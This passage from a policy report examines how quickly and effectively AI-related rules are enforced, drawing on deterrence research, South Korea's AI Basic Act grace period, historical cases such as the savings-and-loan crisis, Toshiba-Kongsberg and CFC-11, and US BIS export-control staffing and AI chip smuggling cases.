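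The copies of HOPE did improve compliance with duties that officers could check directly. In the four-site trial, 30 per cent of the HOPE group missed a visit to their probation officer, compared with 44 per cent of the others, and fewer failed to pay their fees. In the New Jersey trial of people who owed money to the courts, a formal notice threatening jail raised the share who paid in full from 13 to 39 per cent. A company's duty to file a report by a deadline is much like a duty to attend an appointment, so quick sanctions might work well for it. Smuggling is more like the new crimes that the copies did little to prevent, because the authorities often don't know it has happened.

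HOPE also made punishment more certain and checks more frequent, so the trials cannot isolate the effect of speed. Abramovaite and colleagues tried to separate the three using records from 41 police areas in England and Wales from 1994 to 2008. The average theft case took 104 days from the offence to the end of court proceedings. When the wait grew by 1 per cent, thefts the following year rose by 0.05 to 0.07 per cent, depending on the statistical method. Burglary and violence showed no clear change.

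On those figures, doubling the wait would increase theft by 3.5 to 5 per cent, though actual waits varied by much less than that. Detection mattered more than speed, as a 1 per cent rise in the share of thefts that police solved reduced theft by 0.22 to 0.29 per cent, at least three times the effect of an equal percentage change in waiting time. The estimate for speed is also uncertain, because one of the two methods gave a result that only just passed a lenient statistical test, and because more theft can lengthen court waits. Abramovaite and colleagues used the previous year's waits to reduce that second problem.

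Ordinary discounting explains little of the effect on theft, because at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, delaying a fine by another 104 days reduces its present value by less than 3 per cent. Thieves may care much less about the future than an investor, or they may learn more from quick punishment. Evidence from other research is mixed. Students who answer questions about hypothetical drink-driving tend to respond to the speed of punishment, but a study of real drink-drivers in New York found no effect.

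A company with lawyers and accountants probably calculates more carefully than a thief, so the discounting formula may describe it better. But its competitors may also learn from the delay, because while the case drags on they see a violator making money and going unpunished. In the earlier example with 100 firms, violating became profitable for everyone once more than 50 were doing it. A delay that tempts a few more firms to violate could therefore do far more damage than discounting suggests.

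### When harm builds up during the delay

Some violations continue until someone stops them. Suppose a smuggling ring delivers 1,000 AI chips a month to a forbidden buyer, who starts using them as they arrive. A chip-month is one chip running for one month.

| Months until the enforcer stops the ring | Chips delivered | Chip-months used by then |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| 12 | 12,000 | 72,000 |
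| 24 | 24,000 | 288,000 |

Doubling the delay doubles the number of chips but quadruples the computing the buyer has done, because the early chips keep working while new ones arrive. If the ring is stopped after two years, the buyer's 24,000 chips keep running. If each chip lasts five years, every extra month of delay eventually gives the buyer another 60,000 chip-months.

Chips lose some of their importance with age, as rivals buy faster ones. But seizing them would not take back a model the buyer had already trained.

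For this kind of violation, the enforcer needs to stop the deliveries quickly but can take longer over the punishment. A temporary denial order from BIS stops deliveries while the full case continues. If the order comes after six months instead of 24, the buyer gets 18,000 fewer chips, even if the final fine comes no sooner.

### Harm that a later penalty cannot undo

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, sets out the standard argument about when to rely on penalties imposed after harm occurs. These penalties give a firm too little reason to take care if it could not pay them or expects nobody to trace the harm to it. In such cases, Shavell favoured rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

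Suppose an AI developer has assets of 10 billion. Releasing a new model without a safety test carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the public a trillion, so the expected harm is 10 billion. A test costing 1 billion would remove the risk. The test is worth its cost to society, but it saves the developer only 100 million on average, because the developer cannot lose more than its 10 billion. The developer would therefore do better financially to skip the test, even if a court could seize all its assets the day after the accident.

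Neither faster punishment after the accident nor a larger fine would change that calculation. If a rule requires the test before release, an inspector can find a violation while there is still time to prevent the harm. The enforcer would need the legal power to block the release and staff who can judge the test before the release date.

Shavell also argued against relying on such rules everywhere. Firms often know more about their own risks than a regulator does, so the regulator may demand precautions that cost too much or fail to address the real danger. Checking every firm in advance also costs more than pursuing the few that cause harm. He concluded that the two approaches usually work best together.

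### The case for waiting

A fast decision is more likely to be wrong. Mistakes are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence, because a firm has a reason to comply only if complying makes a fine less likely.

Suppose a careful procedure takes four years and fines 25 per cent of violators but only 1 per cent of firms that obeyed the rule. With a fine of 200, violating adds 48 to what a firm can expect to pay, or 32 after discounting at 10 per cent. A rushed procedure fines 30 per cent of violators immediately, but also 15 per cent of firms that obeyed, so violating adds only 30. The slow procedure deters slightly better and punishes far fewer innocent firms.

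Accused companies also have a right to answer the case against them. Roodman notes that the people in the HOPE trials had temporarily lost some of their civil rights, which made it possible to jail them within days. A regulator that denies a company time to reply may lose on appeal and have to start again.

Regulators have a further reason to be patient when rules are new, because companies may not yet know what the rules require. If a company is fined for misreading a vague duty, other companies learn little about how to comply, and some may withdraw harmless products. This is the main argument for grace periods like the EU's.

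### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI, and must manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring. The law also sets safety duties for the most powerful models. Some critics had wanted the government to suspend these duties. *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the government refused. It offered a grace period on fines instead.

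According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, the Ministry of Science and ICT will generally put off investigations as well as fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The ministry already has the legal power to investigate and fine, so the grace period is a choice to be lenient.

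Many companies did need time. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) describes a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in which 98 per cent had no system in place to comply and nearly half admitted that they were unfamiliar with the details of the law. By September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about the duty to disclose the use of AI (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) quotes an Amazon Web Services policy chief who said it was right to provide guidance first and enforce the law later. His company sells AI services in the region, so it benefits from a lenient start.

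A more critical article from the privacy association IAPP, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Yet delaying the fines probably weakens deterrence only slightly, because they are so small. The ministry can also impose them only on companies that ignore an order to correct a violation, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

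Putting off investigations may do more harm than putting off fines, because the ministry will learn less about which companies are breaking the rules. The Indian pollution experiment showed that inspectors are much more useful when they know where to look. If the ministry had deferred only the fines, it could have spent the year identifying violators. The exception for serious harm does not solve this, since it allows officials to act once someone has died but gives them little chance to find the danger beforehand.

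The grace period was still running in late October 2026, and the ministry had not finished the detailed rules. It had published draft notices on the duties for high-impact AI in March and on the safety of the most powerful models in July, but had adopted neither, according to 박's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). A Korean business federation complained that companies could not tell what to prepare for. The ministry was also revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aimed to issue them in January 2027 and promised them by mid-2027 at the latest, as 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026) reports. Companies had asked the ministry only about ten times to confirm whether their systems counted as high-impact.

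The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, although officials have said they may extend it. If it ends then and the guidelines are delayed until the summer, companies could face fines before they see the final guidance. An extension would avoid that, but companies might reasonably expect another one and put off preparing again. A fixed interval between the final guidance and the first fine would have given companies time to adapt and a reason not to delay.

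### Which rules need fast enforcement

Slow enforcement does limited harm when the rules concern labelling and paperwork, because a company can usually correct the fault later and a regulator can raise the fine to make up for the wait. Delay does more harm when the company may close before it is punished, or grow so large that the penalty no longer deters it.

Speed matters most for rules that keep chips from forbidden buyers or prevent the release of dangerous models. The enforcer has to stop the shipment or release itself, and a prompt fine afterwards is a poor substitute.

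## What happened when earlier rules were enforced weakly or late?

Evidence on how enforcement fails and what fixes it comes from four earlier sets of rules, covering American savings lenders, Western exports to the Soviet Union, a banned gas and European data protection.

### The American savings-and-loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were American lenders that took deposits and made home loans, mostly at interest rates fixed for decades. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board supervised them and ran the government fund that guaranteed their deposits. Each thrift had to hold capital, meaning assets beyond what it owed, equal to at least 5 per cent of its insured deposits. If a thrift's debts exceeded its assets, the board could close or sell it, and the fund covered the depositors' losses.

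Around 1980, interest rates rose so sharply that thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old mortgages. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

The board could not deal with the insolvent thrifts. Until 1984 it generally had only five enforcement lawyers, so it pursued only its strongest cases and softened its orders to keep thrifts from contesting them. Its examiners earned $24,775 on average in 1984, compared with $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and the thrifts hired away the experienced ones. The regional officials who were supposed to act on the examiners' findings worked for institutions that the thrifts owned. Above all, the fund held $6.3 billion, and closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983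 would have cost about $25 billion.

The board had much the same legal powers as the bank regulators, but it lacked money, and the Reagan administration firmly opposed spending any on the thrifts. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would vanish when interest rates fell. The board therefore cut the capital requirement to 4 per cent in November 1980 and to 3 per cent in January 1982. It also loosened the accounting rules, so that a thrift that sold a loan at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and list the unrecognised part as an asset. This was forbearance in Holland's sense and also fits her warning that governments sometimes withhold resources to avoid enforcing a rule.

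Waiting to close insolvent lenders was expensive because they had a reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors 100 and has assets of 95, so closing it today costs the deposit insurance fund 5. If it stays open, it can put its money into a property development that is equally likely to raise its assets to 115 or cut them to 55. The development loses 10 on average, but the owners keep 15 if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails. The fund pays nothing in the first case and 45 in the second, or 22.5 on average, which is more than four times the cost of closing the thrift at once.

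Congress and several states made such gambles easier by letting thrifts make a wider range of investments. California did so while its supervisory department's staff fell from 178 in 1978 to 44 in 1983. Nationally, thrifts' assets grew by 56 per cent in the three years to the end of 1985. When the board tried to tighten its rules in 1984, the industry, the administration and influential members of Congress fought it. The board's earlier leniency also delayed enforcement, because it could not act until a thrift was insolvent under the accounting rules it had loosened.

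In 1991 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses budgets for Congress, estimated the cost of the government's delay in dealing with insolvent thrifts. It studied 1,130 thrifts that the government had closed or sold since 1980 or expected to deal with that year. On average they had been insolvent for 38 months before the government acted, and the total cost was $127 billion in 1990 dollars. *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the study, explains that the CBO then modelled what the government would have paid if it had acted when each thrift first became insolvent. That estimate was $61 billion, so the delay cost $66 billion, slightly more than half the total.

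Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*, criticise this method for counting only thrifts that failed. Some insolvent thrifts recovered, and the government saved money by not closing them. According to the letter in American Banker, there were about 345 such thrifts, and the CBO expected 70 per cent of them to fail eventually. Allowing for the possible survivors reduced its estimate by only $1.5 billion.

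Other economists got different results. Kane and Yu describe a study by DeGennaro and Thomson, who followed 952 thrifts that were already short of capital at the end of 1979, whether or not they later recovered, and found that delay cost between $6 billion and $12 billion. Benston and Carhill looked at 1985 to 1989 and concluded that delay saved taxpayers money. Kane and Yu used the same source of data but found that the cost of waiting rose on average. The studies cover different thrifts and years, so the $66 billion figure is uncertain, though most found that waiting cost more than it saved.

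### A law to prevent forbearance

Bank regulators had also been lenient. In *Bank Supervision* (1991), the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, reported that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. The GAO recommended "tripwires" that would force them to act. That year Congress passed a law requiring "prompt corrective action", which ties the regulator's response to a bank's capital.

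Under the main measure, a bank whose capital falls below 4 per cent of its assets is undercapitalised and must produce a plan to restore it. Below 3 per cent, it faces harsher restrictions. Once its tangible capital, which excludes items such as goodwill, drops to 2 per cent, regulators generally have to close it within 90 days, which leaves them little room to delay.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the law's first serious test. From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks became undercapitalised, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for the 25 banks that failed without going through the law's process. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points,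 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The law triggered action late because capital is one of the last things to fall when a bank gets into trouble. Borrowers stop paying first, and the bank records the losses afterwards. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property came to 3.2 per cent of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, compared with 1 per cent at similar banks that survived. By the time a bank's capital fell below the legal threshold, there was little left to save, and nearly half of the failed banks had spent two quarters or less in the undercapitalised range.

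Regulators usually knew that a bank was in trouble well before it failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO examined, more than 80 per cent had been on a regulator's watch list, typically for 631 days before they failed. Yet half of the 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Regulators had the power to act earlier, but nothing required them to use it until a bank's capital ran low. They acted sooner as the crisis went on, and the share of failed banks with no action until the last 180 days fell to about 22 per cent after June 2009.

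GAO recommended adding earlier triggers, such as a rise in bad loans, but earlier triggers produce more false alarms, which cost healthy banks money and take up examiners' time. Although the 1991 law acted late, regulators told GAO that it still helped state officials close banks despite political pressure, and that the 90 days' notice gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank and bid more for it.

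### Toshiba and Kongsberg

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee called CoCom. Members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, but no treaty bound them, and each country enforced the lists with its own laws and officials. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences and Japan had 34 inspectors, while the main American licensing office had 488.

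The lists included milling machines that could move in three or more directions, or axes, at once, because they can cut complicated shapes. In 1981 a Soviet trading organisation arranged to buy four nine-axis machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company of which Toshiba owned just over half. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers to control them. The machines cost $17.4 million and could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter.

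Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model to an electricity utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg gave its own government a similar account. The Japanese officials approved the licence without noticing that the model on the form was not in Toshiba's sales brochures, or that the company shipped a different machine. Toshiba Machine then disguised four five-axis machines as drilling machines and sold them to the Soviet Union for another $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

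The sales probably came to light because of a failed blackmail attempt. In the Japanese account Wrubel gives, the Moscow manager of the small trading firm that arranged the deal threatened to reveal it unless someone paid him. Nobody did, and he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. American officials said instead that they had pieced the story together from clues. King's College London notes that both accounts may be true.

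Even then, enforcement took more than a year. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, the informant's statement reached the Japanese trade ministry, but the ministry's first investigation failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story. Meanwhile, employees were burning documents in the factory furnaces. The ministry called in the police only after the press reported the story in March 1987.

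By then it was too late to prosecute anyone for selling the machines, because Japanese law set a three-year time limit. In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives of supplying parts and software afterwards. It fined the company 2 million yen, or about $15,700, and suspended both prison sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The fine was less than 0.1 per cent of the price of the first four machines. If the ministry's first investigation had uncovered the truth, prosecutors might still have been able to bring charges over some of the sales.

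Other penalties did far more damage than the fine. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which King's College London says cost the company more than $100 million, over 6,000 times the fine. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. The US Senate voted to ban most Toshiba imports, but Toshiba's large American corporate customers lobbied against it. House and Senate negotiators settled on a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine and on government purchases from its parent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*.

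The scandal also exposed older violations. Norwegian police found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices from 1974 to 1984. Most went first to companies elsewhere in Europe, which attached them to other equipment and sent them on, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Some governments may have chosen to ignore violations. Wrubel says the United States overlooked its allies' evasions for years because it feared pressure would break up CoCom. She also cites a Japanese newspaper report that the trade ministry had advised Toshiba Machine in a memo on how to get around the rules.

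Nobody knows how much harm the machines did. One Pentagon official thought the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to regain its lead in detecting submarines, and other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Soviet Union was also making its submarines quieter on its own.

Afterwards Japan planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80 and raised the maximum prison term from three years to five. Norway planned to increase its licensing staff by about 50 per cent and to check companies' procedures at random. It also proposed extending its time limit for prosecution from two years to ten. This may have mattered as much as the new staff, because smugglers can't be prosecuted if they hide their sales until the time limit has passed.

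### The return of a banned gas

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam until scientists found that it was destroying the ozone layer. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to stop producing it, with a final deadline of 2010 for developing countries. Each government reports its own production, and the treaty has no inspectors like those who check nuclear sites. But scientists have been measuring the gas in the air at remote stations for decades.

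These measurements reveal cheating because CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a fairly well-known rate. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5,000 units of the gas and 100 break down each year. If the total falls by only 50 in a year, people must have released 50. Some emissions are legal because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, but those emissions should decline over time.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of the gas in the atmosphere was falling about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, although governments were reporting almost no production. The rise looked too large to come from old products, so they suspected that someone was making the gas again. Changes in upper-atmosphere circulation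 might have explained part of the apparent increase, but not all of it.

The remote stations could not show where the CFC-11 came from. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) combined wind models with readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, which pick up air blowing over from the mainland. They traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest because much of the world has no station close enough.

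In 2018, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers that openly admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal operations. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their 2008 to 2012 average, and researchers who measured the drop thought China's actions were probably a large part of the reason.

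The illegal production lasted about five years before anyone publicly reported it, but ended fairly soon afterwards. Some of the harm is still to come. Park and colleagues estimated in 2021 that foam and other products in eastern China might hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than they would have without the new production, and much of it will eventually leak. The ozone layer will probably recover with little delay because the production stopped when it did.

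The scientists supplied the information that the treaty's reporting had missed. A government with inspectors on the ground then enforced the rules, and no international body fined anyone.

### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €20 million if that is more. When a company operates in several EU countries, the regulator in the country of its main European office leads the case. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

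Ireland, a small country, thus became responsible for regulating some of the world's richest companies. Its Data Protection Commission had a budget of about €12 million in 2018, and although the Irish government has since more than doubled it, large cases have still taken years. The commission opened an inquiry into WhatsApp in December 2018 and fined it €225 million in September 2021, after other European regulators objected that the fine first proposed was too low. An inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China began in September 2021 and ended with a fine of €530 million in May 2025. The largest fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, grew out of a complaint that the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems had made ten years earlier under an older law.

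Collecting the money has taken longer still. By the end of 2025 the commission had imposed fines of roughly €4 billion and received about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent. It has told critics that Irish law does not let it collect a fine until a court confirms it, and that it cannot ask for confirmation while the company is appealing. The companies have appealed against nearly all the large fines, and some of these cases have had to wait for rulings from the EU's highest court.

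The low figure is therefore a poor measure of the commission's effort, and hiring more investigators would do little to raise it. Delay still benefits the companies. At the 10 per cent return used in earlier examples, Meta could earn €120 million for each year it keeps €1.2 billion, unless a court adds interest. A company may also continue the disputed practice while it appeals if a court suspends the order to stop.

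Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a service that identifies people from them. Because it has no office in the EU, it has no lead regulator there, and each country has to act alone. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands ordered it to pay a total of nearly €96 million between 2022 and 2024. Clearview says European law does not apply to it and has not paid.

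These regulators found the violation and did not act especially slowly, but they cannot collect the fines because Clearview keeps its assets outside their reach. Clearview resembles the "judgement proof" firms that Heyes describes, except that it may well have the money. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could expose managers to arrest if they travelled to Europe.

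In late 2025 the EU also adopted deadlines for cross-border cases. From April 2027, regulators will generally have 15 months to reach a draft decision, with up to a year more for complicated cases. The deadlines should shorten cases like WhatsApp's, but they will not speed up appeals or make Clearview pay its fines.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

In all four cases, somebody had good evidence of the violation well before an authority took effective action. Examiners knew that the thrifts were insolvent, the Japanese ministry had an informant's statement, and European regulators had complaints on file. More staff would have helped more in some cases than in others. Another hundred examiners could not have closed the thrifts without money to repay depositors. But a few engineers checking machines at Japanese ports might have stopped the Toshiba sales.

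The thrifts' losses were huge, but they were financial, and taxpayers could cover them. Nobody can repay the victims of a catastrophic accident in the same way. Bank regulators also had an accepted measure of how close a bank was to failure, even if it showed trouble too late. A developer can estimate before training begins whether a model will cross the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the amount of compute used to train a model is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is.

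Toshiba's machines weighed more than 200 tonnes each, and engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union several times to install them. AI chips fit into ordinary freight, and a buyer can set them up without the manufacturer's help. Chip smugglers therefore need fewer accomplices, and fewer people could inform on them. Stopping some of the shipments still does some good, though, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, whereas the submarine builders needed only a handful of machines.

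The CFC-11 case is the most encouraging of the four and perhaps the least like AI. The factories could not avoid releasing gas into air that scientists in other countries were free to sample. A data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but neither reveals what its chips are computing. The Chinese government also had little reason to protect small foam companies that were breaking its laws, whereas it would have much more reason to protect a company obtaining advanced chips for the country's AI industry.

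Data protection law is the closest match, since it involves some of the same companies, the same European courts and similar fines based on revenue. The AI Act avoids one weakness of data protection law by putting the AI Office, instead of a national regulator, in charge of general-purpose models. Many data protection breaches continue for years, so a late order to stop can still prevent much of the harm, but no order can bring back the copies of a dangerous model once a developer has published it for anyone to download.

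## How much can US export-control officers check, and how much gets past them?

The BIS staff who enforce the rules on AI chips also pursue illegal exports of firearms, aircraft parts and toxic chemicals. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told a House committee in July that BIS enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The staff shortage explains only some of the violations they miss.

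### Staff and money

The administration has asked Congress to more than double the enforcement staff for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

| Fiscal year | Budget of the whole bureau | Budget for enforcement | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |

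The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million for 2026. It received $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

Of the 370 extra enforcement posts in the 2027 budget request for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 290 are for agents. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators in 2025. In its 2026 request, it calculated that adding 193 more would cut the average load from 23 cases to between 6 and 10. Another count in the same document puts the starting load at 26 cases plus 19 leads. The calculation works if the total number of cases stays the same, since 150 agents with 23 cases each have 3,450 in all, or about ten each for 343 agents. But more agents would also uncover more violations, so the load would probably fall by less.

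Officials disagree on how many officers work abroad. Kessler told Congress that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. At a hearing five months earlier, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove had counted only 11 officers who carry out end-use checks abroad, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. BIS itself had counted 12 in 2025. Kessler's figure may cover all funded posts, including some still vacant. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), relaying reporting by The Atlantic, still put the number of agents abroad at about a dozen in November 2026.

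Congress has not yet decided on the request. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* includes the full $450 million, and the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* includes $414.2 million. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that a stopgap law keeps most federal spending at 2026 levels until 11 December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office is already preparing for another stopgap, which would last until 31 March 2027. Both parties' leaders on the issue want more enforcement, but half the fiscal year may pass before BIS can start recruiting with the larger budget.

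More money also can't quickly replace experienced staff. According to RedState, former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, including specialists in semiconductors and export enforcement. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) had already urged the Commerce Department to plan its workforce better. The department also assigned some of its fewer than 200 agents to guard Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, typically three or four at a time. It said the assignments were temporary and that Lutnick had received an unusually high number of credible threats. The assignments took few agents away from other work, and nobody has shown that they delayed a chip case.

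A more serious allegation is that senior officials did not want some cases to go ahead. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites four anonymous sources familiar with the enforcement arm, who said that dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips almost stopped in 2025. One said that officials cut back 50 or 60 investigations after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Investigators began taking cases to the FBI instead. Lutnick's spokesman called the claims that he interfered "completely false". If the sources are right, cases are missing because officials chose not to pursue them, and the 290 new agents would report to those same officials.

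### What an end-use check covers

Analysts in the United States use shipping records, licences and intelligence to choose which exports to check. If the visiting officer finds the goods in place and properly used, BIS rates the check "favourable". If the officer finds a violation, the rating is "unfavourable" and an analyst should open a lead for investigators. If the buyer refuses entry or the officer can't find the goods, the rating is "unverified". After an unfavourable or unverified check, BIS should put the buyer on a watch list so that officials look more closely at its next licence application.

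The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from just over 1,440 in 60 countries the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers posted abroad did about 88 per cent of them. If there were 12 such officers, each averaged about 135 checks, or more than one every two working days. That leaves little time to travel, let alone to count the chips in a large data centre.

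Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before the goods left, when a check could still stop the shipment. Later checks can only show that the goods have gone. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, so it made roughly one pre-shipment check for every 560 applications.

Checks in China are rarer still. BIS selected 174 exports to mainland China and Hong Kong for checks after delivery in fiscal 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). American companies made about 1.79 million exports there that year, so BIS selected about one in 10,000. This ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because sensitive goods are a small part of the total. It is also a poor measure of checks on AI chips. Smugglers usually send those through a third country, so the most useful checks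 are on buyers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

The auditors also found that, of 642 checks BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in its records. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Analysts had not dealt with the results of the other 76 on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year. The rules give an analyst five days to submit a bad result and ten to submit a good one. Because of the delays, BIS failed to put buyers on its watch list in 13 cases and to open leads in five.

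The auditors blamed these problems on poor supervision and a computer system that could not alert anyone to an overdue check. More officers abroad would not have fixed most of them. Supervisors had to open each file to see its status, and managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations and is planning a new system. In the meantime, a monthly list of overdue checks would probably recover more lost information than posting another officer overseas, and it would cost almost nothing.

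### What the penalties show

BIS imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, including penalties in criminal cases it investigated, up from about $16 million in 2024. The agency presents the rise as evidence that it is restoring deterrence.

Most of the year's $108 million in civil penalties came from one settlement, in which Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million. Without that case, civil penalties would have risen from $10 million to only $13 million. In the first six and a half months of the next year, fiscal 2026, BIS imposed more than $258 million in civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, and $252 million of that came from a single settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment.

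The comparison also starts from a very low year. In 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million, nearly as much as all its 2025 penalties combined. BIS has told Congress that its agents have each brought in an average of over $3.3 million a year since 2012. At that rate, even 100 agents would bring in $330 million a year, so the 2025 total looks more like a return to normal than a breakthrough.

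Activity beyond the large settlements increased somewhat. Indictments rose from 112 to 162, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million, although many of the convictions behind such figures are for smuggling guns or laundering money. But BIS detained about 700 shipments in both fiscal 2024 and 2025, and the seizures it reported fell from more than 2,600 to 232. That drop is so steep that BIS may have changed how it counts seizures.

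None of these numbers alone could show deterrence, because in Kleiman's model penalties are also high when deterrence has failed. The fines on Cadence and Applied Materials probably made similar large companies more careful, but they would do little to deter a shell company set up to buy one batch of servers.

The law caps BIS's fines at twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that this is too little to deter violations and suggested that fines might start at four times the transaction's value. That change doubled the expected sanction in the earlier example of the dealer. Peters also warned that higher penalties could discourage companies from reporting their own violations.

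Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). Enforcement did pay for itself in fiscal 2025, when the enforcement arm received $87 million and brought in about $278 million, by Peters's figures. In calendar 2024, however, penalties covered less than a fifth of its budget. Judging agents by revenue would also push them towards rich American companies that can pay, and away from visits that prevent violations but produce no fines.

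### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers, the computers that hold AI chips, to China without a licence. The servers' value is about 20 times the annual budget of the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Supermicro, a Californian company, made the servers, and one of the accused, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder and board member. BIS, which helped to lead the investigation, calls it the largest chip-smuggling case ever. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. Liaw denies the charges, according to CBS News.

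Prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia ordered the servers and that brokers then moved most of them to China. They say the company had nowhere to store or use so many machines, which an officer might have noticed on a visit. But BIS's 2025 list of overseas postings included only one city in South-East Asia, Singapore.

The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, but other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion did.

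### How Epoch AI estimated the smuggling

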